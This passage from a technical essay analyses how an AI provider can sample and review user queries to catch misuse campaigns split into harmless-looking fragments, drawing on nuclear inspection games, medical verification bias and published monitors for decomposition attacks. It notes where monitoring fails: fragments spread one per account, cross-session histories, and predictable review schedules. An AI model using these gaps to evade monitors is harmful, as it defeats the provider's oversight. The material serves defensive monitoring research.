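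The assumption of free movement is extreme. A question vague enough to pass the screen will often get a less useful answer, so the opponent has to ask more questions. Nuclear inspectors account for such differences by following the IAEA's 1982 manual, which bases the sampling rate in each stratum on how much an item there would contribute to the amount a state needs. In the earlier example of 20 kg uranium items, a state that diverted the 75 it needed had a 5% chance of escaping detection. If it took half the amount from these items and half from another stratum, it would have a √0.05, or 22.4%, chance of escaping detection in each stratum and a 5% chance of escaping in both. The overall chance is the same however the state divides the diversion.

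The manual compares this rule with an approximate solution of the inspection game, in which the inspector minimises the worst outcome the state can cause. For the stratum of 20 kg items, that solution gives a sample of 479 and the rule gives 470. The manual finds that differences in inspection cost don't affect the sample sizes once inspectors fix the acceptable chance of a miss. If they checked less in a stratum where checking was expensive, the state could divert material from that stratum. For a provider with a fixed budget, expensive reviews in one stratum would therefore lower the detection probability it can guarantee in every stratum.

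A provider can apply the same rule if it can estimate how many fragments a task needs in each stratum. Suppose the task takes 20 queries if the opponent ignores the screen, and more if every query has to stay unflagged. The table gives the rates that make detection equally likely in both cases, assuming a recall of 0.5.

| Fragments needed if all stay unflagged | Sampling rate, flagged traffic | Sampling rate, unflagged traffic | Guaranteed *D* |
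|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 40 | 2.0% | 0.98% | 17.8% |
| 200 | 8.3% | 0.85% | 57.3% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.52% | 92.6% |
| Task impossible | 50% | 0% | 99.7% |

If an opponent adapts, the screen helps only to the extent that avoiding it makes the task harder. If avoiding it doubles the number of queries, the guaranteed detection probability nearly doubles. Even when unflagged queries are only a tenth as useful as flagged ones, the best plan assigns 83% of reviews to unflagged traffic, because there is so much more of it.

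The provider could estimate these numbers by asking testers to complete harmless stand-in tasks with and without the screen, and counting the queries they need. The result would depend on the testers' skill and on the model. A provider that overestimates how many extra queries it takes to avoid the screen will set its floor too low.

Some strata may be too small to hold a whole campaign. *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) analyses a game in which each hiding place holds a limited number of items and has its own chance of detection. Suppose a hider has ten items, and a small warehouse can hold one while a large one can hold all ten. If the police can inspect only one warehouse and always find what is there, they should always inspect the large one. One item gets through, but inspecting the large warehouse less often would let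 more through on average.

The aim in that game is to minimise the expected number of undetected items, whereas a provider can expose a campaign by recognising one fragment. But limited capacity helps a provider too. If every way of completing a task requires at least five queries that the screen flags, a provider that reviews half of flagged traffic with a recall of 0.5 has at least a 76% chance of detecting the campaign, wherever the opponent moves the other fragments.

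### Why the selection must stay random

Equal detection probabilities protect the provider only if the opponent can't predict which queries will be reviewed. Reviewing every hundredth query gives the same average rate as drawing 1% at random, but anyone who learned the pattern could tell which queries would go unreviewed. The provider should keep its selection of individual queries unpredictable even if it publishes the review rates.

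Random timing also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (Von Stengel, 2016) studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. The other side can see when inspections take place and may break the rules several times, with a different reward for each violation. An inspection in the same period as a violation always catches it and ends the game.

If a violator who is caught loses only the reward for that attempt, the solution is to inspect in the current period with probability *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of inspections left and *n* is the number of periods left (not fragments). With three inspections for 30 days, the probability is 3/30 on the first day and, if that day passes without an inspection, 3/29 on the second. This is equivalent to choosing three of the 30 days at random. If there is also a penalty, the inspector is slightly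 less likely to inspect in the current period. With one inspection for ten periods and a penalty equal to the reward, the probability in the first period is 1/11 instead of 1/10.

These probabilities don't depend on how valuable each violation is or how many have already succeeded. For example, thefts of nuclear material may bring little benefit until the last one completes the amount needed for a bomb, but the inspector can follow the same schedule without knowing how far the thefts have progressed. That would suit a provider with a small monthly budget for expensive investigations, since it can't see the progress of an undetected campaign either. The result assumes that the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, which may not hold when the main penalty is losing an account.

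Von Stengel also shows that an inspector can gain by committing to the random schedule in advance. In a version of the game where a caught violation hurts both sides, this commitment makes the inspected party obey the rules for as long as any inspections remain. It works only if the inspected party believes the commitment and cares about the penalty. A provider's announcement that it reviews a random share of all traffic would probably deter someone with a valuable business account more than someone who can easily replace a banned account.

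More complicated inspection problems can be very hard to solve. Brown, Sinha and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, prove that finding the best strategy in a general model of threat screening is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. Bahamondes and Dahan (2024), in *Strategic Network Inspection with Location-Specific Detection Capabilities*, show that when one detector can cover several possible targets and the coverage areas overlap, even choosing the best response to a known attack strategy is NP-hard. They develop approximate methods and test them on gas distribution networks. A provider with a few separate strata can avoid this difficulty, because it only needs to find the sampling rates that equalise detection within its budget and draw queries at random at those rates.

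## What a sample with no findings shows

The formulas for a screened budget all depend on screen recall, which a provider can't look up in its records. It knows how many fragments its reviewers found in flagged traffic, but they have read almost none of the unflagged traffic, which contains the fragments the screen missed. The provider can estimate how many were missed by reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic. When misuse is rare, though, reviewers will usually find nothing in the sample, and the provider has to decide how much reassurance that gives.

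### Verification bias

Doctors face the same problem when they evaluate a screening test for cancer. They mostly biopsy people who test positive, so they rarely find the cancers that the test missed. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

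Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans represent all 400 patients with normal scans, so the five cancers among them suggest about 50 in the whole group. By the same reasoning, there are about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes's correction needs a fair sample of the people who tested negative. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each had three screening tests. Doctors biopsied 165 men with at least one positive result, but only one of the 221 men with none. That one man, chosen because software had spotted a lesion on his scan, had to represent all 221. Day and colleagues repeat the usual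 advice to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

Unflagged fragments that a provider learns of through a complaint or an investigation pose a similar problem. They are valuable leads, but the provider can't use them to estimate how many such fragments are in all its traffic, because it doesn't know how likely it was to learn of each one.

### Weighting each finding

With random review, the provider knows each query's selection probability. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator counts each finding as one divided by that probability:

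estimated number of fragments = Σ 1/*s*ᵢ

where the sum covers the fragments that reviewers found, and *s*ᵢ is the sampling rate that applied to fragment *i*. A fragment with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 when reviewers find it and as nothing otherwise, so on average it counts as one. If reviewers recognise only a share *r* of the fragments they read, each finding counts as 1/(*s*ᵢ*r*). The medical correction follows the same principle, and *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* describes it as inverse weighting.

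Suppose the screen flags 20,000 of a day's million queries, and perfect reviewers read 8,000 flagged queries and 2,000 unflagged ones. They find 20 fragments in the flagged traffic and one in the unflagged traffic. Counting the findings gives a screen recall of 20 out of 21, or 95%. But each flagged finding represents 2.5 fragments, and the unflagged one represents 490. The screen therefore caught an estimated 50 fragments and missed 490, a recall of 9%.

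That estimate is very unstable. If the screen missed 50 fragments a day, its recall would be 50%, but on 90% of days the 2,000 reviews would find none of the missed fragments and the estimate would be 100%. On the other days it would be 9% or less. The estimated number of missed fragments would be correct on average over many days, but no single day's recall estimate would be near 50%.

Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. In their scan example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans would raise the corrected recall from 57% to 77%, and finding none would raise it to 100%. They also cite a cervical cancer study that found no missed cases and so reported 100% recall after correction. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

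The provider therefore has to combine results from many days. An error of no more than 20% requires roughly 100 positive findings, according to *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019), which describes how YouTube estimates the share of videos that break its rules. At 2,000 unflagged reviews a day, collecting 100 missed fragments would take about 980 days.

False positives can also swamp the estimate. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest in which a language model labels a random sample of content every day. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its positive labels are false. The standard correction is

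true share = (measured share − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

where *f* is the false-positive rate. In the provider's case, a rate of 0.1% would produce two false findings a day in the 2,000 unflagged reviews, adding 980 imaginary fragments to the estimate. Subtracting them helps only if the provider knows *f* very precisely. If *f* were really 0.11%, the corrected estimate would still be about 98 fragments too high, when the true number is 50. It is safer to have several people check every finding, which costs little because there are so few. Pinterest likewise sends the findings with the most influence on an unusual result to specialists before accepting it.

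### The rule of three

If a share *p* of unflagged queries are fragments, the chance that *m* random reviews by perfect reviewers find none is (1 − *p*)^*m*. The provider can ask how large *p* could be before a clean sample became a surprise. Taking a 5% chance as the limit,

(1 − *p*)^*m* = 0.05

and for a small *p* the solution is about −ln(0.05)/*m*, or 2.996/*m*. Rounding up gives the rule of three: after *m* reviews with no findings, the 95% upper bound on the share is about 3/*m*. Had the true share been higher, at least 95% of such samples would have contained a finding. With imperfect reviewers the bound is 3/(*mr*), because a share *r* of the fragments they read would be recognisable to them.

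If all 10,000 daily reviews went to the 980,000 unflagged queries and found nothing, the upper bound on fragments would be 0.03% of those queries, or 294, enough for 14 complete campaigns of 20 fragments each. With a review recall of 0.5, the bound would double to 588 fragments.

| Clean reviews of unflagged traffic | Bound on missed fragments per day, *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
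| 500 (5% of one day's budget) | 5,880 | 11,760 | 58,800 |
| 10,000 (one day's budget) | 294 | 588 | 2,940 |
| 300,000 (thirty days' budget) | 9.8 | 19.6 | 98 |

The last row bounds only the daily average. Thirty days at 9.8 fragments a day again make 294, and all of them could have arrived in one afternoon. At a fixed sampling rate, the bound on the total stays at about 3/(*sr*), however many days pass without a finding. A provider that reads 1% of unflagged traffic can therefore never rule out that a campaign of 20 fragments has passed through.

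The bounds for imperfect reviewers also assume that every fragment is equally likely to be recognised. If reviewers always recognise some kinds of fragment and never recognise others, a clean sample limits the first group to 294 fragments but does not limit the second.

Reporting an upper limit is established practice on social networks. Meta estimates how often people on Facebook and Instagram see content that breaks its rules. When it finds too few examples of a violation to give an estimate, it publishes a 95% upper limit instead, such as no more than four views in 10,000. A random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would justify that figure. The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, doesn't work when a sample has no findings, because the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero.

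### Proving that a screen misses little

Suppose the provider's screen flags 50 fragments a day. If reviewers check 10,000 items from the unflagged traffic and find no misuse, the screen could still be missing as many as 294 fragments a day, so its recall could be anywhere from 15% to 100%.

To show that recall exceeds 90%, the provider has to show that the screen misses fewer than 5.6 fragments a day, since 50 is 90% of 55.6. By the rule of three, 3/*m* × 980,000 has to be below 5.6, which takes about 530,000 clean reviews by a perfect reviewer. That would use the whole review budget for 53 days, or 106 days with a review recall of 0.5, and leave none for flagged traffic. If all the reviewed queries came from a single day, about 385,000 clean reviews would be enough, because the sample would cover 39% of that day's unflagged queries.

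Finding one fragment during the reviews would not prove that the screen is bad, but the provider would need more reviews to support the claim. It is harder to prove that a screen catches most misuse when the misuse is rarer. If the screen flagged only five fragments a day, the provider would need 5.3 million reviews with no findings to support the same claim.

### Hidden warheads and what may remain

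The rule of three doesn't give the probability that misuse is below the bound. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about how much misuse was likely before the review. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, does this kind of calculation for nuclear weapons hidden among satellites. The treaty bans these weapons from orbit but doesn't provide a way to check for them. Huber proposes inspection satellites that would fire a beam of high-energy photons at other satellites and detect the neutrons a warhead would release. The study simulates inspections of 7,852 Starlink satellites with this equipment, which nobody has yet built for space.

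As with the fragments of a campaign, the chance of missing all *d* warheads is about (1 − *sr*)^*d*, where *s* is the share of satellites checked and *r* is the chance of recognising a warhead. With a 10% sample and a 90% chance of recognition, a state that hid five warheads would face a 37.6% risk of discovery.

Huber then turns the question round and asks what a clean inspection implies. If every possible number of warheads was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

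probability of at most *d* warheads = 1 − (1 − *sr*)^(*d*+1)

For five warheads, the detection probability is 43%, so a 10% sample with no findings leaves a 57% chance that there are more than five. For 20 warheads, the exact calculation gives 86%. Huber considers 43% a weak assurance but thinks a 37% risk of discovery may be enough to deter a state.

For a provider with 10,000 clean reviews of 980,000 unflagged queries and a review recall of 0.5, the same formula gives only a 10% probability that at most 20 fragments remain. The 95% bound is about 585, almost the same as under the rule of three. But the formula treats all numbers of fragments as equally likely before review, which is a strange assumption for a provider because it makes half a million fragments as plausible as none. If the provider instead thought there was an even chance that the day's unflagged traffic contained one 20-fragment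 campaign and nothing else harmful, 10,000 clean reviews would lower that chance only from 50% to 47%, so a clean day is hardly any evidence against a single campaign, though it is good evidence against widespread misuse.

Satellites also stay in orbit, so inspectors can build up coverage of the same fleet over the five years that Huber allows. A provider, by contrast, receives new queries every day, so a clean sample from yesterday is evidence about today's traffic only if users' behaviour has not changed.

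### Seeded tests

A provider can measure screen recall much faster by planting fragments itself. In a seeded test, staff prepare campaigns, send the fragments through the service like ordinary queries and count how many the screen flags. They know where every fragment is, so they don't have to search for the misses. If the screen flags all of 30 independent seeds, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 10%. Reaching the same bound with real traffic took 530,000 clean reviews. Staff can measure review recall in the same way by placing seeds in the review queue without the reviewers' knowledge.

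The result holds for campaigns like the seeds but may not hold for others. Staff can only plant kinds of misuse they have thought of, and the screen's developers have probably thought of the same ones. The web-traffic screen that Kisielewicz and colleagues studied would have scored very well on a test seeded with familiar attacks, even though it missed almost every attack from a family it had not trained on. If 80% of real fragments resembled the seeds and the screen flagged 95% of those but only 5% of the others, recall would be 95% on the seeded test but 77% on real fragments.

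Planting more fragments from the same campaigns makes a recall estimate only slightly more precise, because a screen tends to miss fragments from the same campaign together. For example, a screen might miss every fragment from half of all campaigns and flag 80% of fragments from the rest. If 20 fragments are planted from each of 50 campaigns, those 1,000 fragments measure recall only as precisely as 73 fragments from 73 different campaigns. Planting a few fragments from each of many campaigns would be better.

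Dobi and colleagues met a related problem when checking Pinterest's labelling model. Before using the model, they require it to do well on examples labelled by policy experts. But examples chosen for convenience give the wrong error rates if the model makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen content, so they also have people check a random part of each day's real sample. A provider could measure its reviewers' false-positive rate this way, since benign queries are plentiful, but it would learn much less about recall because the sample would contain hardly any fragments of misuse.

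### Estimating misuse and catching it

The best way to divide reviews for measuring misuse differs from the best way to catch it. If stratum *h* has *N*ₕ queries, a small share *p*ₕ of which are fragments, and perfect reviewers read *m*ₕ of them, the variance of the estimated total is about

Σ *N*ₕ²*p*ₕ/*m*ₕ

For a fixed number of reviews, this is smallest when *m*ₕ is proportional to *N*ₕ√*p*ₕ, so the sampling rate is proportional to the square root of the risk. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman. Liu cites his 1934 paper on stratified sampling. The rule has the same square root as Press's search rule because both minimise a sum of risks divided by sampling rates. Unlike Press's rule, it doesn't depend on the inspector forgetting earlier checks.

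Suppose each day's traffic contains one campaign with 12 flagged and eight unflagged fragments, and review recall is 0.5:

| Division of 10,000 reviews | Reviews of unflagged traffic | Detection probability | Standard error of the estimated daily total (true value 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on flagged traffic | 0 | 96.8% | No estimate for unflagged traffic |
| 80/20 | 2,000 | 93.2% | 89 |
| Neyman | 8,511 | 38.7% | 46 |
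| Uniform | 9,800 | 9.5% | 63 |

Neyman allocation gives roughly half the standard error of the 80/20 split, but the provider would catch 39% of these campaigns instead of 93%. Even with Neyman allocation, one day's estimate is useless because its standard error is more than twice the number it estimates. Averaging over many days reduces the error under either allocation, but the 80/20 split needs about 3.7 times as many days to reach the same precision. If the mix of traffic is fairly stable, the provider can wait for a better estimate, whereas a campaign it misses today may be finished by tomorrow.

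Neyman allocation also relies on risks that the provider must estimate from past findings. Liu warns that if past samples turned up no violations in some range of scores, a simple calculation sets the risk there to zero and the system never samples that range again. Liu's remedy is to draw between 10% and 50% of the sample at random, regardless of estimated risk. At 10%, no finding can count for more than ten times what it would if the whole sample were drawn that way.

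Sampling too steeply by risk can make the estimate less precise. Pinterest bases each item's chance of selection on its number of views multiplied by its risk score, which raised the share of rule-breaking items in the sample six- to elevenfold across three policy areas. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the fourth power of the score instead made the confidence interval 2.9 times as wide, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then had very large weights in the estimate. When they made the score less accurate, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed almost unbiased. A provider can therefore use an imperfect screen to choose what to review and still measure what the screen misses, as long as it records every query's selection probability and never sets one to zero.

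## Sampling queries, accounts or groups of related queries

In the calculations so far, one recognised fragment was enough to expose a campaign. But reviewers can recognise some campaigns only when they see several fragments together. The treasure-hunt contestant's question about river ports looks suspicious only to someone who has also read the questions about old churches and closed stations. The chance of detecting such a campaign depends on whether the provider samples single queries, whole accounts or groups of queries that seem related.

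### When reviewers need several fragments

Suppose reviewers recognise a campaign once they have read any *k* of its *n* fragments, and never before. Under uniform sampling, the number of fragments they read follows a binomial distribution. The chance of reading exactly *i* of them is C(*n*, *i*) × *s*^*i* × (1 − *s*)^(*n*−*i*), where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* fragments from *n*. The detection probability is the sum of these chances from *k* upwards:

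*D* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *s*^*i* × (1 − *s*)^(*n*−*i*), for *i* = *k* to *n*

It is quicker to subtract the chance of reading too few fragments from 1. With 20 fragments and a 1% sampling rate, reviewers read none of them 81.8% of the time, one 16.5% of the time and two 1.6% of the time. That leaves 0.10% for three or more. *D* is 1.7% if two fragments are enough and 18.2% if one is enough.

At low sampling rates, the detection probability *D* is roughly C(*n*, *k*) × *s*^*k*, where *n* is the number of fragments in a campaign, *k* is the number reviewers need to see, and *s* is the sampling rate. *D* therefore rises with the *k*th power of the sampling rate. For a 20-fragment campaign, doubling the rate from 1% to 2% raises *D* from 18.2% to 33.2% when reviewers need one fragment, and from 0.10% to 0.71% when they need three. To catch half of all such campaigns, the provider has to review 3.4%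 of its traffic if reviewers need one fragment and about 13% if they need three.

These figures also assume that someone connects the queries from a campaign. If three of a day's 10,000 reviewed queries come from the same campaign, they may go to three different reviewers, with nothing to show that they are related.

Vets use the same arithmetic when they test some animals in a herd and call the herd infected if enough of them are positive. *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies*, a study of a cattle virus, found that requiring more positive animals lowered the share of infected herds detected and raised the share of healthy herds correctly cleared. *Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs* gives an example in which the blood test detects only 4.3% of infected carcasses and half the animals in an affected herd are infected. The chance of at least one positive sample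 is 54%, and the chance of two or more is 18%. Both figures fit the binomial formula for about 36 samples per herd. Vets can lower the cut-off and accept more false alarms, but reviewers can't do the same when a single fragment looks like ordinary work.

### Reading whole accounts

The provider could instead choose accounts at random and read everything in them, which statisticians call cluster sampling. Selecting 1% of accounts still means reading 1% of queries on average, but reviewers see all of a selected account's fragments together. If one account sent all 20 fragments, *D* is 1% whether reviewers need one, three or all 20 to recognize the misuse.

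If a campaign uses several accounts, and *a* of them contain at least *k* fragments each, the detection probability is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*a*. The table compares the two designs at a 1% sampling rate. Reviewers judge each account separately under account sampling, but can combine any fragments they have read under query sampling.

| Design and spread of the 20 fragments | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 |
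|---|---|---|---|
| Query sampling, any spread | 18.2% | 1.7% | 0.10% |
| Account sampling, one account with 20 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Account sampling, four accounts with five each | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Account sampling, twenty accounts with one each | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |

When reviewers can recognize the misuse from one of its 20 fragments, reading a whole account is wasteful because the other 19 add nothing. When they need three fragments, account sampling is ten times as likely as query sampling to detect the misuse if all the fragments are in one account, and about forty times as likely if they are spread over four accounts. It never detects the misuse if each account has only one fragment.

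Account sampling also loses its advantage over query sampling at higher rates. For campaigns in one account with *k* = 3, the two designs catch the same share of campaigns at a sampling rate of about 3.8%. At 10%, query sampling catches 32.3% of campaigns and account sampling catches 10%.

The provider can also combine the designs by choosing some accounts and reading a random part of each. All the rows below require the same amount of review on average. Reviewers need three fragments from the same account.

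| Accounts chosen | Share of each account read | *D*, one account with 20 fragments | *D*, four accounts with five each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.004% |

If an account contains 20 fragments, reading a random fifth of its queries turns up at least three fragments 79% of the time. The provider can therefore check five times as many accounts with the same amount of reading and still recognise most of the campaigns it comes across. If the account contains only five fragments, a fifth of its queries rarely includes three. A provider that knows little about how campaigns spread might read half of each chosen account, which in both columns is at least as good as reading the whole account.

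Partial reading also helps with very busy accounts. If one account sent 100,000 of the day's million queries, reading them all would use ten days' review budget. Limiting the number of queries read per account avoids this, but the more benign queries the account sends, the fewer misuse fragments reviewers are likely to see.

### One weak signal as a trigger

A fragment that doesn't reveal a campaign may still seem slightly odd. If the treasure-hunt contestant asks for river ports "in the same format as the other two lists", a reviewer might wonder what those lists are. The provider can therefore have reviewers read a random sample of queries and, when one seems odd, read everything linked to it.

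Let *t* be the probability that a reviewed fragment triggers this wider reading. If the wider reading always exposes the campaign, the detection probability is

*D* = 1 − (1 − *st*)ⁿ

With a 1% sampling rate, 20 fragments and *t* = 0.2, this formula gives a detection probability of 3.9%. It is the same as the formula for imperfect reviewers, with *t* in place of *r*, but a high *t* is easier to achieve than a high *r* because the reviewer only has to find the fragment worth a second look. The result is the same for one account with 20 fragments and for four accounts with five each, if any five fragments are enough to reveal the misuse on a second look.

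If reviewers need three fragments to recognize the misuse, a review triggered by the first or second comes too early. Losing those two chances to detect it lowers *D* to 3.5%, unless reviewers return to the account later.

Almost all the extra reading comes from benign queries that trigger a wider review. A 20-fragment campaign causes an average of 0.04 triggers, while a 1% false-trigger rate produces about 100 among the day's 10,000 reviews. If reviewers read a history of 50 queries for each false trigger, they read 5,000 more queries. In general, if a share *g* of reviewed benign queries cause false triggers and the average history has *H* queries, total reading grows by a factor of 1 + *gH*. To stay within the original budget, the provider has to divide the size of its first sample by the same factor.

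| False-trigger rate | Extra queries read, *H* = 50 | *D* within the original budget, *H* = 50 | Extra queries read, *H* = 500 | *D* within the original budget, *H* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 3.7% | 5,000 | 2.6% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 2.6% | 50,000 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 25,000 | 1.1% | 250,000 | 0.2% |

For a campaign in one account, a trigger beats reading 1% of accounts in full as long as *gH*, the false-trigger rate times the number of queries in an account's history, is below about 3. The false-trigger rate can therefore be as high as about 6% with histories of 50 queries, but only about 0.6% with histories of 500.

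*H* is also larger than the size of a typical account, because a randomly chosen query is more likely to come from an account that sends many. Suppose half of all queries come from accounts that send ten each and half from accounts that send 1,000 each. The average account has about 20 queries, but the average history behind a sampled query has 505. The provider can limit the reviewing work by reading only part of a long history at first.

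Triggers work much better when reviewers sample from queries flagged by a screen. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 20,000 queries, including 12 of the campaign's 20 fragments. If reviewers start with 5,000 of the flagged queries, each flagged fragment has a 25% chance of being reviewed and, overall, a 5% chance of triggering wider reading. *D* is then 46%. The other 5,000 reviews cover 100 histories of 50 queries each, so the plan fits the budget if no more than 2% of the flagged benign queries trigger wider reading.

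Ecologists use a similar method to count rare animals that live in groups. They divide an area into squares, search a random sample of them, and search the neighbouring squares wherever they find an animal. Thompson (1989), in *Adaptive Cluster Sampling*, described the general design, in which any selected unit that meets a condition brings further units into the sample. A drawback is that nobody knows the final sample size in advance. Mecatti, Sismanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential adaptive strategies for sampling rare clustered populations*, propose designs that search more intensively around positive cases within limits on budget and logistics. They also correct their estimates for oversampling places with many cases, and a provider that wants to estimate total misuse needs the same correction.

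### Whether reviewers recognise a full history

The calculation for triggers assumes that reviewing a full history always exposes the campaign. The evidence for this is strongest when all the fragments are in one conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks that include agent tasks, image generation and question answering, and tested a small language model that judges each new request together with the earlier ones. With a carefully written prompt, this monitor defended against 93% of the attacks and outperformed Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini. It also cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

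The study calls this kind of defence "surprisingly easy", but part of its success may come from the scoring. Pramod and colleagues note that DecomposedHarm gives credit for any flag at or before the request that makes the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flags a user before they have done anything wrong therefore gets the same credit as one that flags at the right moment.

Long histories spread over several conversations are harder to review. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave a language model every message from many sessions in chronological order. When the signs of an attack were visible only across sessions, the model caught roughly half the share of attacks that it caught on an easier set, even though the logs fitted comfortably into its input. Detection fell less in a version that kept only the 50 most relevant fragments. The test was small, with 54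 scenarios in each set, one family of models and unoptimised prompts. If reviewers recognise only half of the full histories they read, the 3.9% detection probability falls to about 2.0%.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic summarises the histories of users who let its model Claude operate a computer. A language model reduces each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (short pieces of text), to a summary of a few hundred. It then reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern with references to particular interactions. Only the overall pattern can show whether a request to click a button on a website came from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

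Human reviewers start with the report. If it suggests misuse, they read the interactions it refers to, along with a random sample of others. In the company's tests, people judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues say the reports on whole users were also reliable in practice, but give no recall for them. A summary might leave out a detail that seems harmless alone and matters only in combination with another, and reviewers need such details to recognize a split task.

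Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, try to avoid this loss by keeping a checklist for each user. Experts list the components that a harmful task requires, and a language model reads each session's answers and records which components the user has obtained. The system counts each component once and flags the user when a chosen fraction of the list is complete. This is a *k*-of-*n* rule in which the *k* components must be different. If 20 fragments cover five components with four fragments each, requiring three different components instead of any three fragments lowers the detection probability under 1% query sampling from 0.10% to 0.06%.

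Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 cases that mixed ordinary conversations with attempts at phishing or making incendiary weapons:

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Reads the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Magnet's precision is calculated from its recall and its reported F1 score of 84.0%, which combines precision and recall. Most of the improvement comes from looking across sessions, and the checklist adds only three percentage points. Precision would be lower on a real service, where attacks are far rarer than in the test set. Magnet also detects only tasks that experts have already broken down, and Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses a single account.

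The first row gives a rough idea of *t*. The test tasks had three or five steps, each in its own session in the split version. If sessions were independent, a recall of 44.6% per attack would correspond to between 11% and 18% per session, close to the 20% assumed for triggers above. The comparison is loose because a session can contain several queries and the detector was judging whether there was misuse, which requires stronger evidence than mild suspicion.

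### Grouping related queries across accounts

When each account contains only one or two fragments, the provider has to connect the accounts before anyone can read the fragments together. The stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues presented in May 2026 looks for these connections in the content. First, a standard monitor, which is a language model, scores the current request and its conversation for suspicion from 0 to 1. The system then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects.

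Next, the system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters, which takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. It adds the request to the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. The system keeps each cluster's most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and adds up the highest few scores. When the total passes a threshold, and enough of the conversations are individually suspicious, a second language model reviews the current request together with the most suspicious related ones, then allows or refuses it. A single request with a high score can also trigger this second check.

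This design's trigger needs several weak signals instead of one. The standard monitor scores every request, so the sampling rate for the first check is 100%. Detection then depends on whether enough fragments look suspicious and end up in the same cluster. If each of 20 fragments had a 20% chance of doing both, at least three would do so in 79% of campaigns. If poor clustering halved that chance to 10%, the figure would drop to 32%. Requiring more signals also limits false alarms, which would otherwise build up in any cluster about a popular subject.

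Brown and colleagues tested the monitor by mixing attacks on cybersecurity exercises with benign conversations from public collections of coding and web-browsing work. Benign conversations outnumbered attack conversations by ten or a hundred to one (for example, 27,200 to 272). They tested 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different benign traffic. Both monitors used the same small language model and the same instructions about what counts as misuse. They measured recall by campaign, and the false-positive rate as the share of benign conversations in which a monitor refused anything.

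| Benign traffic | Monitor | Campaign recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| Ten times as much | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| A hundred times as much | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| A hundred times as much | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor improves recall by about six to twelve percentage points. Some of the drop in recall between the two traffic levels comes from the stricter false-positive rate. Brown and colleagues say the advantage persists but narrows as benign traffic grows very large, though the results in the table don't show this narrowing.

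With a hundred times as much benign traffic, a looser setting of the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns with a false-positive rate of 4.30%. To match that recall, the standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of benign conversations. The paper also measured time to detection, the number of harmful steps before the monitor flags one. On its measure for the slowest cases, the stateful monitor took 25.4 steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so this measure combines late detection with no detection. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay, because the second language model rarely ran.

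Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor with full access to its workings. They found that related fragments sometimes landed in neighbouring clusters, so the final version considers several nearby clusters. Old suspicious examples also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The monitor did flag requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The same was true of ordinary jailbreaks, because people tended to reuse variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

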